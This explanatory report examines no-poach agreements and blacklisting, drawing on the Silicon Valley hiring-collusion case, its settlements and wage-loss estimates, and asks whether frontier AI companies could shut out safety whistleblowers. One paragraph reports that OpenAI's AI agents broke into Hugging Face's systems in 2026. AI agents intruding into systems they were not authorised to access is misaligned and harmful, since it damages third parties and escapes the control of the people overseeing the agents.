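# No-poach agreements and the risk of blacklisting among a few frontier AI employers

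## What are no-poach agreements and blacklists, and why ask about AI companies?

A no-poach agreement is an agreement between employers not to recruit, or not to hire, each other's workers. A blacklist is a written list or an unwritten shared understanding by which several employers refuse to hire a particular person. Employers tend to keep both secret from the people affected. The best-documented no-poach agreements in technology are those Apple, Google, Intel and several other companies had between 2005 and 2009. Blacklists have a longer history, mostly in other industries.

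No-poach agreements and blacklists have become relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies employ most of the people who build the most advanced systems, and some of those people have begun to say publicly that the work is dangerous or that their employer is careless. A critic whom all of these companies refused to hire might have nowhere left to do this work.

### One engineer under three restrictions

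The mildest restriction is a no-cold-call agreement. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010), filed in its case against six of the Silicon Valley companies, describes cold calling as contacting another firm's employee directly, by any means, when that employee has not applied for a job. Employers with a no-cold-call agreement may still consider people who apply. Under a full no-hire agreement, they turn applicants away as well. Some employers choose a version in between and ask the current employer's permission before trying to hire someone. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025) classify all of these as no-poach agreements.

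Nora Lindqvist, an invented engineer, trains large language models at one of five companies that do this work. Her employer has a no-cold-call agreement with one rival. Because the rival's recruiters never call her, she doesn't learn that they would pay her a third more, and she never uses that figure to ask her manager for a raise. She can still get a job there if a friend mentions it and she applies.

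Under a no-hire agreement, her application fails because of where she works, however good it is. Her colleagues' applications would fail too, though all of them can still apply to the other three companies. If the two companies have instead agreed to ask each other's permission first, she may get the job, but her manager learns that she is looking.

Now suppose Lindqvist has told a newspaper that her employer skipped safety tests, and all four rivals have blacklisted her. Her colleagues can still get jobs at these companies, but she cannot, even if she resigns first, because the rivals are refusing to hire her specifically rather than anyone who works for her employer. The blacklist may have no end date, and the rivals can reject her without giving the reason.

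The two practices therefore differ in whom they affect and what employers gain. A no-poach agreement usually covers a whole workforce. Nearly all the Silicon Valley agreements covered every employee of both firms, whatever the job. The main effect is on pay. Workers learn what they are worth from outside offers, and their employers have to match those offers. When the offers stop, the Department of Justice argued, the normal way of setting wages stops working properly. A blacklist saves employers almost nothing in wages because it covers only one person or a few, but it can punish those people and frighten colleagues who see it happen.

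No-poach agreements and blacklists can also work together. A worker who knows that a no-hire agreement stops the nearest rivals from hiring them has more to lose by annoying the boss, even if nobody has written a list of names.

US labour officials use the word "blacklisting" somewhat more broadly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces many federal whistleblower laws, defines it as intentionally interfering with an employee's ability to obtain future employment. Its guidance page for workers, *Retaliation*, lists blacklisting alongside firing, demotion and failure to hire. Under that definition, one former manager acting alone can blacklist someone. This report uses the narrower sense, in which several employers refuse to hire the person.

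Two terms in a worker's contract with a single employer can have similar effects, without any deal between companies. A non-compete clause bars the worker from joining a competitor for a time after leaving. A non-disparagement clause bars the worker from criticising the employer, often after leaving too.

### Three ways to shut out a dissenter

A dissenter is an employee who openly objects to what the employer does. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at work to a manager, an authority or the public. Many people are both, but a researcher who argues in a staff meeting against taking a military contract is a dissenter who has no wrongdoing or danger to report. The law may treat that researcher quite differently from a colleague who reports a falsified test result.

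The most obvious way to keep either of them out of work is for employers to agree not to hire them. The employers might circulate a list, or one executive might tell another that a certain person is trouble, and both might understand that neither will hire that person. Lawyers call it a group boycott when competitors agree not to deal with a particular person or firm.

Employers can also reach the same result without any contact. Each of the four rival companies reads the newspaper story, concludes that Lindqvist might go to the press again, and refuses to hire her. These are independent refusals, decisions that an employer makes alone even if others decide the same.

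One powerful employer can also pressure the rest. According to the Department of Justice, Adobe accepted Apple's request for a no-cold-call agreement because it faced likely retaliation if it refused. That request concerned a whole workforce, but the same threat would also work to keep a company from hiring one named engineer. A young AI company that rents its computing power from a larger rival might give in quickly.

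Lindqvist can't tell the three apart, because all she has is four rejections. To prove an agreement, she would need evidence connecting the decisions, and the companies hold the messages that might provide it. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission say that an illegal agreement can be informal and even unspoken, and that companies break the law by making it, whether or not they carry it out. As evidence, they consider discussions between companies, an invitation to join a plan followed by conduct that fits it, and parallel behaviour that demonstrates a shared understanding. The law can therefore treat successful pressure as an agreement. But four companies may well behave alike for separate reasons, without any shared understanding.

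Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US federal statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including agreements about hiring. Some of these agreements are illegal under the per se rule, which requires no proof of their actual effects.

Whistleblower laws are federal and state statutes that forbid employers from retaliating against workers for making certain kinds of reports. Whether an employer violated them depends on why it acted, so the worker does not have to show that several employers acted together.

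Section 1 distinguishes between a company's own decision and an agreement among companies, as a recent lawsuit on a different subject illustrates. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't mind if a company decides by itself to slow down for safety, but object to the companies agreeing to do so together. The same distinction would apply to a refusal to hire Lindqvist.

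LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies a section of California's Labor Code as the most important existing whistleblower protection for employees of frontier AI companies. That section covers reports that someone has violated a law or regulation, but not warnings about a serious public danger that breaks no law.

A single case could fall into both gaps. If Lindqvist warned of something dangerous but legal, and each rival then decided on its own not to hire her, Section 1 would not apply and the California statute might not either, even if the companies made no secret of their decisions.

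### The companies, and why their number matters

Employer market power is an employer's ability to pay less or offer worse terms because workers have few alternatives. Economists also call it monopsony power, since a monopsonist is the only buyer in a market, in this case of labour, just as a monopolist is the only seller. Few workers have only one possible employer, but even a worker with five can be badly exposed to this power, as some simple arithmetic shows.

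In a small market, a person can be effectively blacklisted even if no blacklist exists. Suppose that each rival, deciding alone, has a 90 per cent chance of turning a known critic away. With four rivals, the chance that all of them refuse is about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). With nineteen, it is about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, and real decisions would hardly be statistically independent, since the companies read the same news and share some of the same fears. That would make it even more likely that all of them refuse.

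Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few. In late 2026 the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called SpaceXAI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that all five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge of self-regulation, on 29 September 2026. The sixth signatory was Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use to train their models.

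*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counted models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent among the frontier models of March 2025, along with models from the five American companies. But for an engineer settled in San Francisco, a job in China is not a very practical alternative.

The possible employers for AI staff may include organizations that don't develop models. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission note that firms can compete for workers without competing for customers. For example, aircraft manufacturers and their parts suppliers may hire from the same pool of engineers. By that reasoning, Nvidia competes with OpenAI for staff. A university or a small research institute might too, though with very different pay and without the same computing power. The number of alternative employers Lindqvist has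 depends on the kind of work she wants to continue doing.

### The worry and the reply

Blacklisting is a worry because there are so few frontier AI employers and the skills are so specialized. Someone who has spent years learning to train the largest models can use all of that knowledge only at an employer that trains them, whereas a surgeon who falls out with one hospital can try hundreds of others. The harm would extend beyond the person blacklisted, because outsiders rely on such people to learn what is happening inside these companies.

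In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Some said they feared retaliation, given the history of such cases across the industry. Bommasani and colleagues, writing later as official advisers, similarly found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to counter it.

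*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US programme that pays people who report securities violations. Three quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, so the employer often knows who is behind a warning by the time it reaches the public.

Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, recount that a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They write as advocates for whistleblowers, but Nolan (2026) reached much the same conclusion in a news column, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*: for now, the companies alone decide what the public learns about their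 safety incidents.

The firings in that title took place on 1 October, two days after the White House accord. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Whoever is right, the researchers would be blacklisted only if the other companies also refused to hire them.

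Companies that compete fiercely for staff have good reason to hire a rival's critic who has rare skills, and a company that joined a blacklist would lose talent to rivals that didn't. The best researchers are in extremely short supply. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that bidding in 2025 took pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of these researchers openly criticise company strategy and keep their jobs. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there.

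William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler both left OpenAI and signed the 2024 letter, and according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, both now work at Anthropic. This is good evidence that a public critic can move from one frontier company to another, but weaker evidence about the rest of the market, because both joined the same company and nobody has published a count of the critics who applied somewhere and heard nothing.

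Competition between AI companies is also weaker evidence against collusion than it first seems. Apple and Google competed hard for engineers too, and this gave them a good reason to agree to stop, since fiercer bidding meant an agreement would save them more. Frontier AI companies already talk to one another about matters other than hiring. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. Still, the Silicon Valley agreement saved the companies money by lowering wages, which a blacklist would not do. The old case shows that technology companies can collude over staff and keep it quiet for years, but it doesn't show why they would do so against one troublesome engineer.

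A critic's chances of being hired elsewhere may depend largely on what they said. A researcher who accuses OpenAI of carelessness could be an asset to Anthropic or Google. Any of the five companies would be more reluctant to hire one who says that nobody should be building these systems at all, and each could decide that without consulting the others. Researchers with nine-figure offers probably have enough bargaining power to speak out, but a junior engineer or policy analyst, whom a company can replace within a month, may not.

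## What did Apple, Google, Intel and the others agree, and how was it enforced?

Most of what outsiders know about the Silicon Valley agreements comes from emails and testimony in a class action that a few former employees brought on behalf of tens of thousands of others. In August 2014 Lucy Koh, the federal judge in San Jose hearing the case, refused to approve a settlement and reviewed the evidence at length to explain why. In *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, Koh (2014) was deciding only whether the companies had offered enough money, and no jury ever decided whether they had broken the law. But she quotes the executives' own messages, and many of them leave little doubt about what the executives meant.

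### Six agreements between pairs of companies

The oldest agreement was between two film studios, Lucasfilm and Pixar. In 1986 Steve Jobs bought Lucasfilm's computer graphics division and named it Pixar. George Lucas, who ran Lucasfilm, thought that companies like his shouldn't compete for each other's staff, and testified that Lucasfilm didn't have the profit margins for a bidding war. Pixar's president, Edward Catmull, agreed that the two studios wouldn't compete for each other's staff.

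Collins's *High Tech Employees "No Poach" Antitrust Litigation*, a set of teaching materials from New York University's law school, reprints the court documents that describe the terms. Neither studio would cold-call the other's employees. If an employee applied anyway, the hiring studio would notify the current employer when it made an offer. It wouldn't raise that offer if the current employer made a counter-offer, so an animator couldn't get the two studios to bid against each other.

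Jobs ran both Pixar and Apple until 2006, and Apple soon made similar agreements with other companies that competed for the same engineers. The class action covered six agreements among seven companies: Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe, Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm.

| Companies | When it began | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixar and Lucasfilm | Roots in the mid-1980s; in force by January 2005 | No cold calls, notice of any offer, no second bid |
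| Apple and Pixar | Pixar asked Jobs's permission from 2004; formal terms in April 2007 | No direct approaches to each other's employees |
| Apple and Google | February 2005 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intel | Intel on Google's list from 2005 | No cold calls |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | No cold calls |
| Google and Intuit | April 2006 for 18 employees; June 2007 for all | Google would not cold-call Intuit's employees |

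Some of these dates are earlier than the government's. For example, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* (2010) dates the Google–Intel agreement to "no later than" September 2007, but Intel was on Google's list two years earlier.

The department alleged only that the companies had banned cold calls, but some executives went further. Pixar asked for Jobs's permission before offering a job to anyone at Apple, including people who had applied on their own. In 2006 a senior Google executive and Bill Campbell, an adviser to the company, agreed that Google should phone Intel's chief executive before making an offer to an Intel employee, even one who had approached Google first. Apple and Intel also had an understanding, outside the six, not to hire top technical talent away from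 each other. An engineer could therefore apply to another company, impress it and still not get the job because the current employer objected.

The government brought a separate case over an alleged "handshake" agreement between eBay and Intuit. It ended in a five-year injunction and $3.75 million in damages, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Worker Mobility in Silicon Valley*. eBay's chief executive, Meg Whitman, had also called Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, to complain that Google was driving up salaries across Silicon Valley. A year after the call, Google put eBay on its do-not-call list.

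The network may have been much larger than these eight companies. Conversable Economist's *The Silicon Valley No-Poach Conspiracy* (2025) quotes the abstract of a University of Chicago paper that counts more than forty technology firms in it over three decades.

### From chief executives to recruiters

Very few people were needed to set up an agreement. Early in 2005 Jobs heard that Google was trying to recruit from the team that built Safari, Apple's web browser. He threatened Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, who relayed the threat to Google's senior managers as "if you hire a single one of these people that means war." Brin told them not to make new offers to Apple employees or contact anyone new there until they had discussed it. On 18 February Campbell wrote to Jobs that Schmidt had "firmly stopped all efforts to recruit anyone from Apple." That same day Apple's head of human resources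 told her recruiters to put Google on their "hands-off" list and to tell her about any recruiting Google did at Apple.

The companies used lists like that one to turn a private understanding into an instruction to recruiters. Later in 2005, Google had its recruiting director, Arnnon Geshuri, write a formal list of companies that its recruiters must not cold-call, and Schmidt approved the draft. The list eventually covered Apple, Intel, Intuit, eBay, PayPal and the biotechnology company Genentech. Adobe's list was headed "Companies that are off limits." By the summer of 2009, Apple's list included every other company in the class action.

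The companies kept the agreements secret from their engineers, but recruiting staff knew about them. One Google recruiter noted that Apple had a serious hands-off policy with Adobe, though Google was not part of that agreement. Adobe staff wrote that Apple would be a great place to recruit, but unfortunately the two chief executives had a gentleman's agreement.

When a company suspected a breach, its chief executive complained directly to the other company's chief executive. In 2006 Jobs wrote to Schmidt that Google's new mobile phone group was recruiting relentlessly from Apple's iPod team, and asked him to stop it. Geshuri investigated, found no breach and wrote a detailed report. In September 2007 an Intel employee complained to Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive, about losing many people to Google. Otellini forwarded the message to Schmidt and asked for help. Google's recruiting team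 prepared a report for Schmidt, who promised the next day that Google would fire any recruiter who had called into Intel. According to the employees' complaint, the film studio Pixar also contacted Lucasfilm twice in 2007 about suspected breaches, and Lucasfilm changed what it was doing.

In 2007, a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer. Jobs forwarded the message to Schmidt and said he would be very pleased if Google stopped doing this. Google fired the recruiter within the hour and made a "public example" of the dismissal to discourage others. Schmidt apologised to Jobs, who forwarded the apology to a colleague in human resources with only a smiley face. (*Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2021) dates the exchange to 2005 and has Jobs send the smiley to Schmidt, but Koh cites the court exhibits and is probably right.) Schmidt also told Campbell that he'd had another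 recruiter fired for approaching an eBay executive.

The executives seem to have known that the agreements could get them into trouble. When a Google vice president asked Schmidt whether he minded sharing the do-not-call list with competitors, he replied in an email the court later read that he would rather do it verbally, because he didn't want to "create a paper trail over which we can be sued later". When an Intel recruiter asked Otellini about the agreement with Google, he replied: "We have nothing signed. We have a handshake 'no recruit' between eric and myself." He added that he didn't want this widely known. Pixar, by contrast, told its human resources staff to keep written proof that they had not actively recruited from Apple, in case Apple ever accused them of it.

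This evidence survives because people wrote it down. If Schmidt had always followed his own advice, the employees' lawyers would have found much less. The executives may also have had other understandings that they discussed only by phone.

### The men who sat on several boards

Campbell held positions at three of the companies, as chairman of Intuit's board, co-lead director of Apple and adviser to Google. Otellini ran Intel and sat on Google's board. By 2007 Schmidt was running Google and sat on Apple's board, and Arthur Levinson sat on the boards of both Apple and Google.

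This made it easy for news of one agreement to reach the other companies. Google's directors discussed the agreement with Apple at board meetings that Campbell and Otellini attended. Brin and Schmidt both testified that they would have told Otellini about it, and Intel's own expert witness accepted that Otellini probably knew of Google's other agreements from serving on its board. Google's list gave the same starting date for its agreements with Apple and Intel. Campbell also used his influence at Google to help Intuit, which he chaired. Google's restriction at first protected only 18 Intuit employees, but Google extended it to all Intuit employees at his request.

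Information about pay also passed between the companies. Otellini "lifted from Google" a document on the bonus plans of several companies, including Apple and Intel. Human resources staff at Adobe and Intuit exchanged confidential figures on how much their companies would pay that year, even though the two had no agreement with each other and competed for the same people.

The defendants said that each agreement was a separate arrangement between two firms, and several pairs of the firms had no agreement. Judge Koh nevertheless found ample evidence of a single "overarching conspiracy". Jobs or Campbell was involved in all six agreements, the terms were nearly identical, and she doubted that real competitors for talent would have shared such sensitive pay data. A jury might have disagreed, which the employees' own lawyers listed among the main risks of a trial. The shared directors helped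 but weren't essential, since Apple and Adobe reached their agreement through a short exchange of emails between their chief executives.

### The Paris engineers

In 2006 Google was planning an engineering centre in Paris and wanted to hire Jean-Marie Hullot, an engineer who had worked at Apple and may still have been there; the court record is unclear. A Google executive wrote to Steve Jobs to ask whether Google could make Hullot an offer.

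Jobs did not answer in time, so the executive turned to Campbell, reasoning that Jobs would probably return a call from a member of Apple's board. Campbell contacted Jobs, who wrote to Google the same day to ask exactly what Hullot would work on. Once satisfied with the answer, Jobs said the hire would be fine with him.

Two weeks later Hullot and the Google executive wrote to Jobs again, asking to hire four of Hullot's former Apple colleagues. Three had already left Apple and the fourth had given notice. Jobs promptly replied, "We'd strongly prefer that you not hire these guys."

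Google then gave up the Paris centre entirely. The executive told Jobs that he and Hullot had made the decision because of Jobs's strong preference, and forwarded the exchange to Brin, Campbell and Google's other founder, Larry Page.

This episode is the closest thing to blacklisting in the record. Apple and Google had only a no-cold-call agreement, but here Google turned away specific people. Three of them had already left Apple, so rejecting them did not protect Apple from losing employees. They needed a former boss's approval to work for his rival, and quite possibly never knew that anyone had asked him.

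The arrangement also hurt Google, which gave up an engineering office because the head of another company had expressed a preference. Koh does not mention any threat in this exchange, though Google's executives would have remembered the one Jobs had made the year before.

Still, this case involved only one company deferring to another. Nothing in Koh's order suggests that Apple warned other employers about the four engineers, or that the engineers had criticised Apple or reported anything. Jobs may only have wanted to stop Google from building a team of former Apple employees. But Google could have handled a request not to hire a troublesome researcher in the same way, with a few emails between senior executives.

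### Who gave in and who refused

In May 2005 Jobs complained to Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, that Adobe was recruiting Apple employees. Chizen thought the two companies had agreed only to avoid soliciting each other's senior employees, and proposed to keep it that way. Jobs replied that he would then tell Apple's recruiters they could approach any Adobe employee below the rank of senior director. Chizen immediately gave in, offering to stop soliciting anyone from Apple if Apple would do the same. The next day Adobe's head of human resources told her recruiters about the new rule.

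Chizen had worried in another email that year that, if he refused, Jobs would poach from Adobe "just to prove a point" and lure away its best Mac developers with extraordinary pay. Competing for another company's staff is legal and usually good for the staff. But Adobe had more to fear from that competition than Apple did, and promising not to recruit was an easy way to avoid it.

Apple had less success pressuring Palm, a smartphone maker. In the months before August 2007, Apple had hired about 2 per cent of Palm's workforce, while Palm had hired several Apple employees, including a prominent executive, Jon Rubinstein. Jobs phoned Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, and proposed that neither company hire the other's employees at all. He suggested that Apple might sue Palm for patent infringement if it refused.

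Colligan refused in writing. He told Jobs that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal" and that he couldn't deny people a job at Palm simply because they worked for Apple. Jobs replied that this was not satisfactory. He pointed out that Apple had far more money to spend on lawyers, and advised Colligan to look at Apple's patents before making a final decision. Colligan did not agree, and he and Jobs did not communicate about the proposal again.

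Palm refused even though it was much weaker than Apple, so the pressure did not always work. Its chief executive warned Jobs in writing in August 2007 that such agreements were probably illegal, but Apple kept its existing ones for about two more years.

Facebook also refused to join, and Google ended up paying its employees more. In 2007 Brin wrote that Facebook was creating "a real retention problem", and a month later Google began making counter-offers within an hour to any employee Facebook tried to hire. In March 2008 Geshuri found that Facebook was cold-calling the team that kept Google's services running. He considered asking Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, to stop and to agree to a mutual do-not-call list. He also suggested extra pay to keep the team together, or an all-out campaign to hire Facebook's people in return. Campbell preferred to negotiate, writing,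 "We have to get a truce."

Facebook turned Google down and kept hiring its employees. In 2010, after losing a significant number of people, Google studied Facebook's recruiting and a month later announced the "Big Bang", which raised the base salary of every salaried employee by 10 per cent and gave each employee $1,000 in cash. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's human resources, said the company was responding to rising departures and that start-ups didn't have the cash to match the raise.

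Koh saw this as evidence of what open competition for staff would have done to pay all along. It's a good example but an imperfect one, because by 2010 Google had also suspended its agreements with Apple, Intel and Intuit and may have expected more calls from them too. Still, it shows that even when companies keep their agreements not to compete for staff, a single company outside those agreements can force them to raise everybody's pay, as happened at Google.

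### How the investigation began

The Justice Department began investigating the agreements in early 2009. *The Washington Post* first reported the investigation on 3 June, and *Justice probing tech company recruiting* (2009) summarised the story the same day, describing a review in its early stages that involved Google, Yahoo, Apple, Genentech and others. Foremski (2009) relayed a report that government lawyers had sent letters to at least a dozen large technology companies. eWeek's *DOJ Investigating Apple, Google, Intel for Hiring Practices* (2010) said the investigation had been under way for more than a year by April 2010.

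It is less clear what prompted the investigation. Gibson, an economist who studied the effect of the agreements on pay, writes that a whistleblower prompted it, but gives no source. IZA's summary of Gibson's study, *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022), repeats the statement, but IZA also published the study, so the summary adds no independent support. An earlier draft of the study, which has the same title as the summary, introduces the investigation in almost the same words but does not mention a whistleblower.

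Gibson may have learned about the whistleblower between drafts, and governments often keep their informants' names secret, so the claim could well be true. It matters because many recruiters and human resources staff had seen the lists. If one of them went to the authorities, an insider revealed the secret after about four years. If none of them did, they all kept quiet until the government found out some other way. Without better evidence, the origin of the investigation is unknown.

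### What happened in court

The Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar on 24 September 2010 and announced a settlement the same day. In December it filed a similar case against Lucasfilm and Pixar. The companies accepted compliance measures and promised not to make or enforce any agreement that restrained them from competing for employees. That promise went further than the ban on cold calls that the department had alleged. The department did not seek fines or employee compensation.

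None of the companies admitted wrongdoing. Google said it had suspended its agreements in late 2009 as the department raised concerns, and that there was "no evidence" they had hindered hiring or affected wages, according to a news report on the website of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. An Intel spokesman said the company did not believe it had broken the law.

A court approved the five-year settlement with the first six companies in March 2011, so it should have expired in 2016. Google is the only one of the six that now counts as a frontier AI company, and for about ten years it has been subject only to general antitrust law on no-poach agreements.

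Employees who wanted compensation had to sue for it, and under federal antitrust law they couldn't use the government's settlement as evidence of a violation. Siddharth Hariharan, a software engineer who had worked at Lucasfilm, filed the first case in May 2011. Four other engineers soon filed their own, and the court combined the cases.

The engineers first had to persuade Koh that they could sue on behalf of everybody else, which meant showing that the same evidence could prove harm to nearly all of the employees. This was difficult because most of those employees would never have received a cold call. The engineers argued that each call would have raised other people's pay too, because news of outside offers spreads and because the companies tried to pay similar employees similar amounts. An episode at Adobe illustrates the first reason. The company gave an immediate raise to a star employee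 who had interviewed at four other companies and knew that his college friends earned about $15,000 a year more than he did.

In April 2013 Koh rejected the engineers' proposed group of more than 100,000 employees, partly because it looked too broad. But she let them try again, and noted that the companies had held back many documents and key witnesses until after the hearing. That July, while the engineers' second attempt was pending, Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for a total of $20 million. In October she accepted a narrower group of about 60,000 technical and creative employees. She wrote that she could not identify another case with so much documentary evidence at that stage.

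In April 2014, one month before the trial was due to start, the other four companies (Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel) agreed to pay $324.5 million. After lawyers' fees and costs, each employee would have received about $3,750 on average. Michael Devine, one of the engineers who brought the case, objected that this was too little.

Koh agreed with Devine, mainly because of a comparison with the earlier settlement. The three companies that settled first had paid 5 per cent of the affected employees' total compensation, and they settled for $20 million. The remaining four had paid the other 95 per cent, so at the same rate they owed 19 times as much, or $380 million. Their lawyers suggested counting employees instead, which would have reduced the figure to $230 million, but Koh pointed out that the settlements divided the money according to pay.

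She was also troubled that the remaining companies were offering proportionally less than the first three, which had settled when the employees' case was at its weakest. The employees had since won nearly every important ruling, so she thought the remaining companies should pay proportionally more.

The four companies then raised their offer. Gibson reports that they settled for $415 million in 2015, which brought the total from all seven to $435 million. That was $35 million more than Koh's minimum for the four, but far less than the roughly $3 billion that the employees' expert said the agreements had cost them.

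Because the companies all settled, no court heard their full defence. They maintained that the agreements had helped them work on joint projects. Koh had found no document linking the agreements to those projects, and Chizen had admitted that Adobe's agreement with Apple wasn't limited to projects they shared. The companies also had six economists ready to challenge the employees' estimate of their losses, and Koh had not yet decided whether the per se rule applied.

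## How much did the agreements cost workers, and did the penalties match?

Even the lower estimates of what workers lost are several times what the companies paid. The employees' expert put the losses at about $3 billion, and an economist who later used quite different data arrived at nearly the same total, though the two totals agree less closely than they seem to. It isn't obvious that a ban on cold calls would lower pay, since anyone at Apple who wanted to work at Google could still apply there. The Technology Policy Institute's *Antitrust and High-Tech* argued that the effect was probably small for this reason.

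### How one phone call can raise ten salaries

Suppose ten engineers on a team each earn $100,000, and a rival calls one of them with an offer of $115,000. Matching the offer for that engineer alone costs the employer $15,000 a year. But the other nine may hear about it, and an employer that wants to pay similar people similar amounts then has to raise all ten salaries, which costs $150,000 a year. If the two companies have agreed not to call each other's engineers, all ten miss out on the raise, including the nine the rival would not have called.

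The companies in the class action did care about this kind of consistency. Rejecting the first large settlement in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*, Koh (2014) described how Apple set a minimum, middle and maximum salary for each job level and required managers to seek extra approval to go outside the range. A former Apple recruiter testified that comparing a candidate with the rest of the team "was the biggest determining factor on what salary we gave." Pixar's Edward Catmull conceded that the agreements existed because recruiting from each other "messes up the pay structure." According to another order in the case, quoted by the American Antitrust Institute (2018), all the defendants had company-wide grades and salary ranges that "left little scope for individual variation."

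The defendants' expert, the economist Kevin Murphy, disagreed. In *Expert Report of Professor Kevin M. Murphy* (2012), he argued that whether a worker lost anything, and how much, depended mainly on individual circumstances. A manager could indeed give one star employee a raise within a salary range without raising anyone else's pay. Pay data are needed to determine how far raises actually spread.

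### Gibson's study

Matthew Gibson, an economist at Williams College, used salary data from Glassdoor, a website where workers report what they earn. His 2020 slides use 198,682 reports from regular full-time staff at eight companies that had at least one agreement (the seven in the class action, plus eBay) and at other companies in the same industries. The comparison companies that appear most often are Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco (Gibson 2021, *Policy Brief*).

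The companies chose when to start their agreements and may have started them because pay was already rising, so Gibson relies on how the agreements ended. The federal investigation forced the companies to stop in 2009, and its timing probably had nothing to do with how Apple's engineers were paid compared with Amazon's.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much pay rose in each group afterwards. Here is an example with invented figures:

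| Average engineer's salary | 2009 | 2012 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding companies | $94,000 | $110,000 | $16,000 |
| Other companies | $90,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

If pay at the colluding companies would otherwise have risen over the three years as it did at the other companies, the remaining $6,000 of their increase came from the end of the agreements. Without the agreements, they would have paid $100,000 in 2009 instead of $94,000, so they were holding pay down by 6 per cent. They still paid more than the other companies in both years, so a comparison of 2009 pay alone would have made them look generous.

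Gibson's actual equation works in percentages, using the logarithm of salary. In simplified form:

ln(salary) = job at that company + job in that year + city + δ × agreements in force + error

The first term removes any lasting pay difference between, say, engineers at Apple and engineers at Amazon. The second removes pay changes common to all engineers in a given year. δ then measures how far pay at the colluding companies fell short while the agreements lasted.

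In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Gibson finds that the agreements reduced salaries at the colluding companies by 5.6 per cent on average. The Upjohn Institute funded the research, and its summary, *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, equates this to about $28,000 per worker over five years. Gibson's 2021 estimates show that the pay gap was roughly 5 per cent from 2007 to 2009, was still substantial in 2010 and 2011, and had closed by 2012.

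Earlier versions gave other figures, partly because they measured something else. An early abstract (Gibson, 2021) reported a loss of about 2.5 per cent per agreement, or roughly 5 per cent for the average affected worker, who was under about two agreements. Gibson then estimated the average effect of all a company's agreements together, first at 4.8 per cent and by March 2024 at 5.6 per cent. The abstract gave no reason for the revision, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The standard error in the 2020 slides implies a range of about 2 to 9 per cent for a worker under two agreements.

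Stock bonuses fell much further, by about 40 per cent in Gibson's policy brief and 48 per cent in a 2022 summary of Gibson's working paper. These estimates are less reliable because fewer than one in five of the reports in the 2020 slides include a stock bonus.

Job satisfaction fell too. On Glassdoor's five-star scale, workers at the colluding companies rated their pay and benefits 0.2 stars lower during the agreements, and their career opportunities 0.1 stars lower. Their ratings of senior leadership hardly changed, which Gibson takes as a sign that most workers didn't know about the agreements.

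Human resources staff knew about the agreements, and their pay doesn't seem to have suffered. In a 2019 draft, Gibson suggests that the companies may have kept it high to discourage whistleblowing. The same draft points to a simpler explanation, which is that human resources staff are non-technical, and non-technical staff in general lost little or nothing.

### Leamer's $3.05 billion

Edward Leamer, the employees' expert, had pay records from the companies but not from other employers, so his *Expert Report of Edward E. Leamer, Ph.D* (2012) compared each company's pay during the agreements with its pay before and after them. He estimated that the agreements lowered pay by 1.6 to 20.1 per cent, depending on the company and year, with most estimates below 10 per cent. By 2014 he put the total loss at $3.05 billion.

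Murphy broke the same regression down by company and got very different results. Lucasfilm and Pixar appeared to have overpaid their staff throughout. Google, Adobe and Intel had overpaid in some years, and Apple's underpayment shrank. In a later report, Murphy (2013) said that two statistical fallacies virtually guaranteed the kind of result Leamer had found, even if one person's pay had no effect on anyone else's.

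Koh accepted some of the defendants' criticisms in 2013, when she refused to let the case proceed on behalf of all employees. A year later she ruled that Leamer could testify. Courthouse News quotes her as calling the regression a reasonable method capable of showing "generalized harm to the class". Her ruling decided only whether a jury could hear the estimate, and no jury ever heard it.

Gibson's results support Leamer on the main point, that pay was lower on average, and Gibson calls them inconsistent with Murphy's. But the results are an average for eight companies, so one company, perhaps Pixar, may not have underpaid anyone.

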